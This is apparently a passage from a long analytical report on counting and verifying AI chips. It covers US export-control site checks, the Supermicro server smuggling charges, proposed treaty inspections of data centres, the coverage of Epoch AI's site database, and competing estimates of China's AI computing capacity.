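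That ratio may understate the coverage of AI chips. As BIS pointed out in its reply to the May audit, most American exports, such as farm products, are outside its jurisdiction or carry little risk. One visit to a large campus could also cover more AI chips than hundreds of visits to small buyers. The relevant figure is the share of exported AI chips that an official has later seen. The public version of the June audit doesn't have the data to estimate it, because BIS had the product categories blacked out.

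The auditors found that 99 of the 642 verifications were still open in BIS's records, and for 23 of those nobody had made the visit. The goods in these 23 cases were worth about $1.75 million in total, less than two Nvidia racks at the $1 million each that a data-centre guide quoted to Axios. So the missed visits can't have concealed a large AI cluster, but they show that BIS had lost track of some of its inspections. In 13 other cases, a company with a bad result hadn't been added to the watch list. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations but rejected their conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that checks are only one part of enforcement.

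Poor records are a bigger problem for anyone hoping to use these checks in an estimate. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General reviewed 157 of the checks related to Russia and Belarus and found that 111 had no shipping records or other supporting evidence in the main system. Specialists later found documents for 79 of these, but for seven they couldn't find even the trip report. A "favourable" rating on its own shows only that an official was satisfied at the time. A dated list of serial numbers from one visit would also let the next inspector see which machines had been removed.

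### Data centres that agree to inspections in advance

BIS can also approve a foreign buyer in advance under its validated end-user programme, which lets American exporters ship certain goods to that buyer without a separate licence for each shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the programme to data centres.

An applicant must sign a statement that it will keep records, use the goods only for approved purposes and allow US officials to review the site, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The committee that decides on applications also considers whether officials need to see the site before approval. *Export License Exception Expanded*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that the host government may also have to give assurances and that four US departments review each application.

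BIS can add conditions about who uses the chips. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS could require a data centre to block certain people's access or bar it from supplying more than a set amount of computing power to countries of concern. An inspector can't check conditions like these by counting racks. If a site has 20,000 chips and may rent no more than 1,000 to customers from a particular country, the inspector needs customer records and a way to verify the customers' identities.

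The programme's status in late 2026 is unclear. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of export controls from the end of the Biden administration, created separate "universal" and "national" versions of the programme for data centres. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. But the guidelines for both versions were still in the regulations in August 2026, according to an unofficial copy, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*. The duty to allow site reviews therefore still formally exists.

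These guidelines require a data centre to meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting, or to have a credible plan to do so. They exclude sites in Macau and in countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. The programme therefore gives officials the best access in countries that already cooperate with them. It can help show whether chips in those countries have stayed where they should be, but it can't help an analyst see inside a Chinese data centre.

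BIS can enforce the conditions mainly by withdrawing an approval. In September 2025 it revoked approvals that had let foreign-owned chip factories in China receive manufacturing equipment without individual licences. Losing an approval would hurt a growing data centre, which would then need licences for its next chips, but it wouldn't remove the chips already in the building.

### The charges over Supermicro servers

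In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to illegally export $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers to China. According to the indictment, the servers went through companies in South-East Asia that stood between the seller and the real buyer. One defendant co-founded Supermicro and was an executive and board member there. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which helped lead the investigation, calls this the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever.

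These are allegations in an indictment of three individuals, not findings of guilt. The summary also gives only one side, because it comes from an agency that investigated the case and has cited it in asking Congress for a larger budget.

The sum is large enough to affect an estimate of computing capacity. If each server held eight AI chips and cost $300,000, $2.5 billion would buy about 8,300 servers with 67,000 chips. The chip count and price per server are assumptions, not figures from the case. That number of chips is two thirds of what xAI announced for its first Memphis cluster.

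If the allegations are true, the companies named as buyers were not the real users, and a visual check at a buyer's address might well have missed the problem. An inspector who sees racks of the expected kind cannot tell by sight whether they are the equipment listed in the paperwork. To confirm that, the inspector has to match serial numbers with the maker's records and return later to check that the same machines are still there.

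A manufacturer's staff can also make such visits. They know the equipment better than a government official does, and they can look up serial numbers in their sales records. But they are checking on a paying customer, so a favourable report is more convincing if it includes serial numbers and dates that an official can verify independently.

### What treaty inspectors would check

An export-control official usually asks about one shipment, while inspectors under an AI treaty would have to check everything a country had declared. The evidence they would need depends on the rule. They would have to count the chips at a site to check a cap on their number, but a cap on the size of a training run would require evidence of what the chips have been doing. Baker gives the example of a rule that training must stop once a model reaches a certain level of skill at cyberattacks, which inspectors could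 enforce only by testing the model.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed list of what inspectors would do inside a data centre. Its main items are below.

| What inspectors would check | What they would learn | What the check depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identifiers | Whether the installed stock matches the declared list | A unique identifier on every chip |
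| Chip models | Whether the site uses only approved types | Labels, or signed responses from the chips |
| Total performance | Whether the site is below an agreed limit | A complete count and the right peak figure for each chip |
| Activity logs | Whether the chips' use matches the declaration | Chips that record their own work |
| Training records | Which large runs took place | The developer's openness, or logs to compare with its records |
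| Signs of tampering | Whether the identifiers and logs are reliable | Opening some of the servers |

The first three checks concern the installed chips and would be possible with today's hardware, given enough access. Checking the activity logs is harder, because advanced chips already in use have no built-in mechanisms for this. Wasil and colleagues suggest adding such mechanisms to existing chips or phasing those chips out.

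The proposals also differ in how much they rely on people. Wasil and colleagues have inspectors count chips and read logs. Baker would have chips report on their own work, so inspectors would mainly need to check that the reporting mechanism was present and undamaged. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds cameras to monitor the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also has inspectors search for undeclared clusters, a different job from counting chips in a known hall.

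Wasil and colleagues describe periodic visits, a permanent presence of inspectors at some sites, and challenge inspections, which a party can demand at short notice when it suspects a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows challenge inspections. The 2025 draft treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence goes furthest, calling for continuous checks on how declared chips are used.

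Inspectors could also visit chip factories. Few companies can make advanced chips, so a small number of inspection teams could cover most production. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating a factory's maximum chip output from its floor area and its number of lithography machines, which print the circuits. Inspectors could also check a few chips from the production line for any mechanism the treaty requires.

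With production and shipping records, inspectors could keep an account for each data centre:

Expected chips = chips at the last count + arrivals − departures

If a site had 40,000 chips at the last count, then received 2,100 and sent away 2,000, it should have 40,100. If inspectors find only 40,040, the operator has to explain 60 missing chips. A few clerical errors are likely at a site this large, so one small gap is weak evidence of cheating, but a gap that grows at every count is much more worrying.

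### How well the nuclear precedent fits

The closest precedent for this kind of accounting is the inspection of civilian nuclear plants. Under the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. International inspectors measure the material, check the layout of the plants and keep parts of them under surveillance. Under the arms-limitation treaties between the United States and Russia, each side likewise declared its weapons, and the other checked the declarations using satellites and site visits.

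According to Baker, the strongest inspection system of each type has had no known major failure. This is encouraging, but the record includes at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. If there were three attempts, a system with only a 37% chance of catching each one would still catch all three about one time in twenty.

Early nuclear inspections concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a weapon while inspections were going on. Governments strengthened the system considerably in response. The nuclear record therefore better supports AI inspections modelled on the stronger systems, since a treaty that only let inspectors count declared chips would be more like the one that failed in Iraq.

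AI chips are harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for 18 site inspections a year, in which inspectors counted things like the warheads on a missile. Missiles are large, and each country had only hundreds of them, at known bases, whereas a single data centre could have tens of thousands of chips. If a country had 50 declared data centres, 18 inspections a year would reach each one about every three years, and by then a company might have replaced most of its chips.

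Chips are in some ways easier to account for than nuclear material. Uranium is often a powder or liquid, so inspectors have to weigh and sample it, and every measurement has some error. Chips can be counted individually and can carry unique identifiers. Nuclear inspectors also have experience with private ownership, since nuclear agreements restrict companies as well as governments. But cloud companies rent their chips by the hour to hundreds of customers, and nuclear plants have no similar arrangement for uranium.

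Speed is probably the most serious difference. According to Wasil and colleagues, the largest AI systems of 2024 took about 10²⁵ operations to train. If a training run reaches 40% of the H100's peak 8-bit speed, the time it needs on 10,000 H100s is:

10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.26 million seconds, or about 15 days

An operator could therefore finish a run of that size between two monthly inspections. If the run used 16-bit operations at half the speed, it would take about 29 days, still less than most months. A visit afterwards might find evidence of the run in logs or power records, but would come too late to prevent it. This is why several of the proposals include continuous monitoring.

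### Covering the time between visits

An operator who wants to hide chips from a monthly inspection has to move them, and moving a large cluster is difficult. In the invented building with 40,000 chips in 556 racks, moving half of the chips would mean removing 278 racks. If a crew needs two hours to drain and disconnect a rack, ten crews would need about 56 hours of continuous work. They would then have to reconnect everything in another building with 40 MW of IT power and enough cooling, and such a building would be hard to hide from a satellite.

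Moving a small number of chips is much easier. Seven racks hold about 500 chips and need 1 MW, and the cooling equipment for that load would look normal on a hospital. Those 500 chips have the computing power of 1,250 H100s, so they could complete the 10²⁵-operation run in about four months under the same assumptions. A treaty that limits only the very largest training runs could still work if 500 chips went missing, but one with a much lower limit could not.

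One way nuclear inspectors cover the time between visits is portal monitoring, in which they stay at a site's exits and check what comes in and out. When they are looking for missiles, they can ignore anything too small to hold one, which leaves only large vehicles. At a data centre they would also have to search people and small parcels, because an AI chip fits in a bag, and companies would probably resist such searches.

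The volume of legitimate traffic should be manageable. If 5% of the invented building's chips fail each year (again an assumption), technicians would replace about 2,000 a year, or five or six a day. If they instead replaced the whole stock over three months, at four chips per tray, 111 trays would leave every day, and reading their 444 serial numbers at a minute each would take about seven and a half hours. The same number would arrive each day, so the portal would need at least two people reading numbers full-time.

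Inside the hall, cameras can record who opens a rack and when. Inspectors can also use seals that show if someone has opened them. The International Atomic Energy Agency already puts seals with unique identifiers on containers of nuclear material. A data centre would need a routine for repairs, since a technician who replaces a failed chip has to break the seal. In the invented building, an inspector would reseal at most five or six racks on a typical day and record the serial numbers of the new parts.

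These methods support one another. If a camera shows a technician removing a tray, the tray should either still be in the hall or appear in the portal record, which should show where it went. If a camera fails for a night, inspectors can check the seals and then a random sample of racks instead of recounting the whole building. If inspectors compare the records, an operator would have to defeat the cameras, seals and portal together to remove chips unnoticed.

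An electricity meter is less useful for this. Wasil and colleagues expect that rough energy measurements may detect only large violations. In the invented building, for example, removing 500 chips would lower the 80 MW load by 1 MW, a drop that ordinary changes in the workload would easily hide.

These measures would show that the chips had stayed in place, but an operator can break a rule on training without moving any chips. Cameras and seals don't show what software the chips run, so inspectors would still need logs, training records or control over the network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes groups of chips with only slow links between the groups. This limit on the network would be the easiest of the three to check, because an inspector can follow a cable without learning anything about the model.

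### Protecting secrets

Locations are the easiest secret to deal with. Nearly all states have told international inspectors where their nuclear energy sites are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Many AI companies announce their largest data centres in press releases. The location of a military data centre would be more sensitive, but Baker's nuclear comparison suggests that governments can accept even that disclosure when they want an agreement enough.

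Secrets about software are harder to protect. Wasil and colleagues propose limited access, in which inspectors see enough to rule out an unauthorised training run but not what the chips are working on. For example, a chip could log a fingerprint of the model at regular intervals. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from a large file that changes if the file is altered. The operator could later show selected records in a secure room, where the inspectors could check that the fingerprints match without taking away a copy of the model.

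Both sides must then trust the device that makes or reads the fingerprints. The operator may suspect that the inspectors have built in a way to copy data, while the inspectors may suspect that the operator has altered the results. As a partial solution, the inspectors can bring several identical devices and let the operator choose one at random to take apart. If it has no hidden way to copy data, the others probably don't either. The inspectors then seal the device they use and check the seal when they return. These steps make cheating risky for both sides, though neither can be certain that the other hasn't cheated.

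Limited access also makes inspectors less likely to find anything unexpected. An inspector walking freely through a hall may notice a row of racks that isn't on the plan, but would miss it if all they saw was a "yes" from a sealed device. A sensible agreement might therefore allow inspectors wide access to the building and very little access to the software, because rack positions and serial numbers are usually less valuable than a trained model.

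Methods for checking chips without exposing data still needed substantial research when Baker wrote in 2023. He recommends developing them before there is a treaty. He also recommends starting with a limited inspection system that governments can expand later. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. International inspections began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear plants, and the two superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones.

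The American programme of site reviews could be a small start of this kind, since it gives officials practice in data centres and gets operators used to inspections. But the programme is one-sided, because American officials inspect foreign sites as a condition of selling chips, while foreign officials have no matching right to inspect American sites. China is unlikely to accept a treaty on those terms, and American companies have yet to experience being inspected.

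## From single sites to the holdings of a company or country

Adding up well-measured sites gives a minimum for the computing capacity a company or country holds, because some of its chips are always at other sites. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. Epoch AI thinks the database covers less than half of the world's AI computing capacity.

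### What a list of sites leaves out

Epoch AI's database lacks some sites because no news report, rumour or older database mentions them. Epoch AI also mostly adds the sites with the most computing capacity first and, with some exceptions, leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. A data centre that has been running since 2023 may therefore be absent even if its location is well known.

Many small sites can together have more IT power than the largest ones. The five largest sites in the database total 4.4 GW. Two hundred unlisted sites of 30 MW each would total 6 GW, and few of them would ever be reported in the news.

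Then there are chips that have left the factory but aren't running yet. Epoch AI assumes that a chip takes about three months to go from sale to use. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, the latest quarter accounts for about a fifth of everything ever sold:

1 − 1 ÷ 2.5^(1/4) ≈ 0.20

So even if no one hid any chips, a perfect list of running sites would fall about a fifth short of cumulative sales. Chips stored in warehouses until a building or customer is ready for them widen the gap further. Cumulative sales also include chips that have since failed, which visitors won't find in racks.

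A country's total also depends on whether it covers the chips on its territory, the chips its companies own, or the chips its companies can use. ChinaTalk names a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves both ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. If Oracle owns the chips and ByteDance rents them, they count towards Malaysia's total by location, America's by ownership and China's by use. A visitor could count every chip there without learning who owns or rents them.

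Adding up the computing capacity of several companies can count the same chips twice. Stargate Abilene has about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, so an analyst who credits them to both companies will double-count them in an industry total. Counting only by owner or only by user avoids this. Merging two lists of sites can also cause double counting if they draw site boundaries differently. Epoch AI usually treats buildings less than 10 km apart as one site if they share an owner or operator, while a list with narrower boundaries may have three entries for the same campus.

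### What 46% coverage implies

The 46% coverage estimate from Epoch AI, with its 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, dates from 3 December 2026. Dividing the listed sum by the coverage gives the implied total:

| Coverage | Implied total, as a multiple of the listed sum |
|---|---|
| 79% | 1.3 |
| 46% | 2.2 |
| 30% | 3.3 |

If the missing sites had as much computing capacity per megawatt as the listed ones, the 15.7 GW would imply a world total of 34 GW, and the interval would imply a range of 20 to 52 GW. The range is wide even though most entries on the list are accurate to within a factor of 1.4, and measuring the 99 sites more accurately would hardly narrow it.

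Coverage also changes slowly, because the world's stock grows while analysts add sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts coverage at 44% in mid-September, when the database had 86 sites. Adding about 13 more over the next eleven weeks raised it by only two percentage points. If the total grows 2.5 times a year, as sales do, the listed sum has to grow by about a fifth in that time to stay at 44%. The estimate for a single site can change quickly, though. An Epoch AI page listed SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 1.11 million H100-equivalents in late November and 1.48 million a few days later.

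#### Why this doesn't check the sales figures

It is tempting to treat the implied total as a second estimate of the world's chips, to set beside the one from sales. It isn't one, because Epoch AI calculates coverage by dividing what it finds at sites by the total it gets from chip sales. Dividing the site sum by that coverage gives back the sales total:

Site sum ÷ (site sum ÷ sales total) = sales total

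Suppose the sites add up to 46 units and the sales estimate is 100. Coverage is then 46%, and dividing 46 units by 46% gives 100. If the world has only 80 units, true coverage is 57.5%, but the calculation still gives 100, with no sign of the error.

Epoch AI's *Changelog* records an error of this kind, corrected in April 2026, in its data on chip owners. The data still counted Oracle's Nvidia chips under "Other" as well as in Oracle's own total, which inflated the sum by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. That equals the computing capacity of twelve campuses like Huawei's at Horinger. Site visits could not have disproved the inflated total, because an analyst could always have attributed the extra chips to sites that nobody had found.

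If the chips counted across known sites outnumber the chips that makers have sold, one of the two totals must be wrong. A count below the sales total doesn't show an error, because some sites may be missing from it. This test is more useful for a single company, whose sites may be nearly all known, than for the world.

A random search would give a more independent estimate of the database's coverage. An analyst could pick 50 districts at random, search satellite images of each one, and compare the results with the database. If the analyst found 1,000 MW of AI data centres and the database already listed 600 MW of that, coverage in those districts would be 60%. This figure would apply only to visible sites, because the search would miss those too small to recognise from above.

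### Three flagship sites and a national total

Visitors mostly go to large, new or showcase sites. Reporters want to see the biggest building, hosts want to show the latest equipment, and analysts can count more computing capacity per day of work at a large site than at a small one. Epoch AI began its database with 13 of the largest sites in the United States, which was a reasonable way to find the most capacity quickly, but a sample chosen this way is a poor guide to what a typical site looks like.

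Suppose a country has 60 data centres on an official register, and visitors have seen only the three flagships. The full picture, which nobody has, is this:

| Group | Sites | IT power per site | H100-equivalents per site | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 3 | 200 MW | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Medium | 17 | 50 MW | 10,000 | 170,000 |
| Small | 40 | 10 MW | 1,000 | 40,000 |
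| All | 60 | | | 510,000 |

Multiplying the flagship average by 60 gives 6 million H100-equivalents, almost twelve times the true figure. Scaling by power is more accurate. The flagships have 500 H100-equivalents per megawatt and the register lists 1,850 MW, which gives 925,000. This is still 1.8 times the true figure because the medium and small sites have older chips, more empty racks and more ordinary servers.

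The analyst can fix this by treating each group separately, keeping the 300,000 from the flagships and visiting, say, five medium and five small sites chosen at random. Even if the average for the medium sites is 30% off, the national total is off by only 10%.

Extrapolating from a new site can also understate what older sites hold, because a campus that opened last month may have one working hall and several empty ones.

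China's official statistics could lead to a much larger error than the invented one. Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, reports that China had 633 large and very large data centres in 2023, along with 60 centres for "intelligent computing", the Chinese term for AI. If all 633 were like Huawei's Horinger campus, they would hold 51 million H100-equivalents, whereas ChinaTalk quotes a total of about 20 million for all the world's leading chip designers. Even the 60 AI centres would hold 4.9 million at that rate, well over twice ChinaTalk's estimate for the country.

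### Counting chips before they reach a site

Chipmakers produce their chips in a few factories, sell them for large sums and ship them across borders. Each stage leaves records, and a count of the chips can start from the records of any stage.

| Count | What it starts from | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Buildings, cooling, racks | Unknown and small sites |
| Production | Finished chips, or the parts that limit how many a maker can finish | Imports, faulty chips and where the good ones go |
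| Sales | Makers' revenue and average prices | Resale, smuggling and later failures |
| Customs records | Declared shipments between countries | False declarations, and who rents the chips |
| Company accounts | Spending on buildings and equipment | How much of it went on AI chips |

**Production.** Chip production is hard to estimate partly because analysts must decide what counts as a chip. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished AI chips, because it lacked enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. The US Commerce Department expected 200,000 chips that year. The Council used 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive assumption, but Epoch AI later adopted that figure, four times the Commerce Department's, as its central estimate.

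Chip output can also be estimated from the supply of a scarce component. For 2026, Epoch AI adds up the memory that Huawei can get from each source and estimates that it is enough for 750,000 chips with a slower type of memory, 430,000 older chips that use up foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 240,000 with Chinese HBM and 80,000 with smuggled HBM. The total is 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship. The Wall Street Journal reports that Huawei itself also expects 1.5 million.

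Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes a count of AI chips sold, based on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. Dividing those chips among companies is harder. Nvidia has said that its five largest customers account for a little over half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each one buys. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates for each company's share and checks them against what the companies spend.

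That check needs some knowledge of each company. Oracle's capital spending in the year to November 2025 was about $35 billion, half of Meta's, but Epoch AI raises Oracle's estimated share of chips because the company leases its data centres and spends the vast majority of the money on computing equipment. Amazon's spending includes retail warehouses, and Google's includes data centres for its own chips. The accounts are more informative for Meta and Microsoft, which rely mainly on Nvidia. Using a rough model of Microsoft's accounts, Epoch AI estimates that the company provided about 18% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, compared with analysts' estimate of 21%.

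The exception is SpaceXAI, whose chips Epoch AI counts from the company's data centres. This works because SpaceXAI has put most of its chips in a few enormous buildings of its own. Visits would give a far less complete total for a company that spreads its chips over dozens of sites and rents more from others.

Epoch AI also combines customs records with production data. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing capacity supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Customs records show which country the chips entered, which an inspector would want to know, but a chip in Johor, Malaysia, counts as Malaysian regardless of who uses it.

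### When two counts disagree

Comparing counts is useful because differences between them can reveal chips that one count missed. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling worth more than $3 billion. At $300,000 for a server with eight AI chips, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 85,000 chips. But at least part of the gap may arise because the two countries value or classify servers differently, or disagree about the origin of goods that passed through several ports. Also, not every server has AI chips.

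The best case for site visits is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, quotes press reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Epoch AI estimates that these are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, which is more computing capacity than it thinks Huawei has running at Horinger.

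Those 50,000 chips may have been in storage, in transit, at a site that Nvidia didn't visit, or in China. Nobody has proved which, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. A second visit would help to tell these explanations apart. Stored chips should turn up in racks within a few months, and chips in transit should have shipping papers. If the chips don't turn up and there are no shipping papers, the case for diversion gets much stronger.

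Analysts can also estimate smuggling without site visits. Epoch AI adds up alleged cases of diverted chips and gets 282,000 H100-equivalents, about 90% of it from Megaspeed and the Supermicro case. It then guesses that between 10% and 80% of smuggling becomes public, and the low end implies eight times as much smuggling as the high end. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. A second method, which multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by how much each one sells, gives a median of 700,000. Combined, they give 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

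The two medians are close, but this is only mildly reassuring because both have intervals that span almost a factor of ten. A single court case can also change such estimates. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000 after the Supermicro charges became public.

### How much computing capacity China has

For China, the estimates differ partly because they answer different questions.

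| Source | What it covers | When | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | Chips in China | About the end of 2025 | 1.8 million |
| ChinaTalk | Chips in China and rented abroad | About the end of 2025 | 2.8 million |
| Official total, if it means 16-bit | AI computing in China | End of 2025 | 1.6 million |
| Official total, if it means 8-bit | AI computing in China | End of 2025 | 0.8 million |
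| Institute for Progress | Chips in China and rented abroad | Autumn 2026 | 4.6 million |

ChinaTalk builds its figure from four parts: about 460,000 H100-equivalents of legal imports, 452,000 of smuggled chips, 904,000 of Chinese-made chips and 1,026,000 that Chinese companies rent abroad. The total has a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025, while ChinaTalk's 2.8 million would be about 14% of 20 million. The estimates differ mostly because they cover different chips. Epoch AI's includes only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips and leaves out smuggled ones. Adding its own estimate of smuggled chips (about 3 percentage points) and ChinaTalk's count of chips from smaller Chinese makers (1 point) brings the share to 9%, close to the 10% from customs records.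 Chips rented abroad add another 5 points.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk took its numbers for legal imports and Huawei chips from Epoch AI. The demand-side half of ChinaTalk's study matches the 2.8 million only because it assumes 20% utilisation, and its author says that both halves could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

#### Official totals

China had 1,590,000 petaflops of AI computing at the end of 2025, according to a speech on the website of its National Data Administration, which a reader cited in a comment under ChinaTalk's article. The comment doesn't specify whether the figure is for 16-bit or 8-bit operations. It equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if it is for 16-bit operations, and half as many if it is for 8-bit. The 16-bit reading fits ChinaTalk's 1.8 million much better, and the local totals for Ulanqab and Horinger also make more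 sense in 16-bit.

This total is not comparable with China's target for the same year, which Hanso gives as 300 exaflops, or 300,000 petaflops. The target covers the country's whole computing capacity, including ordinary servers, and uses 32-bit operations, which an H100 performs about thirty times more slowly than 8-bit ones. The total is five times the target, but this does not show that China beat it.

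#### Rented chips

Rented computing is the least certain of the four parts of ChinaTalk's estimate, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their computing serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say. The Council on Foreign Relations wrote in December 2025 that there was no evidence of a large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company both owned and operated. This is consistent with ChinaTalk's estimate, because American rules let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they are not allowed to own.

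Rented chips also make national totals hard to add up. Some of those million H100-equivalents are available to American customers too, so adding together what each country can use would count some chips more than once. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. I would give this little weight because, as a reader pointed out, the delay matters between the chips in a cluster, not between the cluster and its customer.

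#### Growth in 2026

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, put China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in autumn 2026 and expected 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews. Its estimate for chips rented abroad was about a million, the same as ChinaTalk's, so nearly all of the difference is in the count for China itself, which is 3.6 million compared with ChinaTalk's 1.8 million. Huawei's entire output for 2026 would explain only half of that difference. The rest would have to come from imports, smuggling, other Chinese makers or different assumptions, so it may not all be growth.

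Site evidence can't settle the matter yet. Horinger and the VNET campus in Ulanqab, two of the largest AI sites that analysts have measured in China, together hold about 204,000 H100-equivalents, or 6% of 3.6 million. Most of the remaining 94% is probably in ordinary data centres that nobody has measured. The Federal Reserve (2026) therefore treats its figures for verified Chinese systems as a lower bound, and omits China from its chart of planned AI clusters for lack of information.

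#### Why megawatts and floor area exaggerate

China can build data centres and power supplies faster than it can get chips. Epoch AI's estimates for Horinger imply that each Huawei chip needs 1.6 to 1.8 kW. At that rate, the 1.5 million chips that Huawei makes in 2026 would fill about 2.5 GW of data centres. VNET plans 10 GW by 2036, which alone would take about four years of that output. The million chips that Envision announced for its Galaxy campus would take two thirds of one year's output, though Envision could also hope to import chips.

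A megawatt in China also does less computing. The figures below come from Epoch AI's database and its pages on the two Chinese sites:

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| VNET, Ulanqab | 221 MW | 123,000 | 560 |
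| Huawei, Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| Building 6 at Horinger (projected) | 135 MW | 37,000 | 270 |

An analyst who assumed that Horinger had as much computing capacity per megawatt as Abilene would expect 211,000 H100-equivalents, 2.6 times Epoch AI's estimate. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* cites SemiAnalysis for a similar gap, with a leading Chinese data centre having about 40% of the computing capacity of an American one with equal power. The gap could widen, because Huawei's newer chips are weaker. Building 6 would add 63% to the power of the four finished buildings at Horinger but only 36% to their computing capacity. Comparing American companies by megawatts can also mislead, since Amazon's site in the table has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity.

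Estimates from floor area are even less accurate, because they add more errors to this one. One of the three zones at Horinger has no cooling suited to AI. If the zones were equally large, counting all three would overstate the AI space by half. Assuming full racks instead of 76% occupancy would inflate the estimate by another factor of 1.3, and assuming American chips would inflate it by a factor of 2.5. Together, these errors would make the estimate almost five times the true figure.

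Empty space still matters because chips could fill it later. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing capacity than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. If Washington and Beijing allowed sales on that scale, halls now waiting for chips could fill within months, and an estimate from the previous visit would be out of date.

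### Could a country hide its chips?

A large AI data centre is hard to conceal because its power and cooling equipment is easy to see and construction takes long enough for analysts to notice. Epoch AI used satellite images to follow VNET's first buildings in Ulanqab for roughly a year, from cleared land to operation. Such a project also involves builders, equipment suppliers and a power company, any of whom might reveal it.

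A government could hide AI chips in an existing data centre, where substations and chillers would not look unusual. China had hundreds of large data centres in 2023. A government could also hide the chips in a factory that already draws a lot of power. A satellite image would show the site but not what it is used for, so inspectors would have to go inside.

Chips are much easier to hide when they are spread across many sites. At about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, 100,000 H100-equivalents need 83 MW. A single building drawing that much power is a conspicuous AI data centre, but 83 sites of 1 MW each would be very hard to spot from outside. Slow connections between the sites would make a single large training run much harder, but would affect serving users or running many small experiments far less.

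Spreading the chips across more sites also means that more people know the secret. If each of the 83 sites has a 1% chance per year of being exposed, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is exposed within a year is 1 − 0.99^83, or 57%. But finding one site reveals only about 1% of the chips, unless its purchase records or staff lead to the rest.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats hidden data centres and large, decentralised collections of chips as two forms of one problem. Its main methods for detecting them are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, national intelligence and security features built into the chips. It regards satellite images, suppliers' information, financial audits and inspections for undeclared clusters as less robust supplements. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but how well they work depends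 on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

Estimates of a country's chip supply could in principle reveal hidden chips without anyone finding the building, but those for China are far too imprecise. An undeclared site as large as Horinger would hold about 4% of the chips ChinaTalk estimates are in the country. The 90% interval for smuggled chips alone spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, as many as sixteen such sites would hold.
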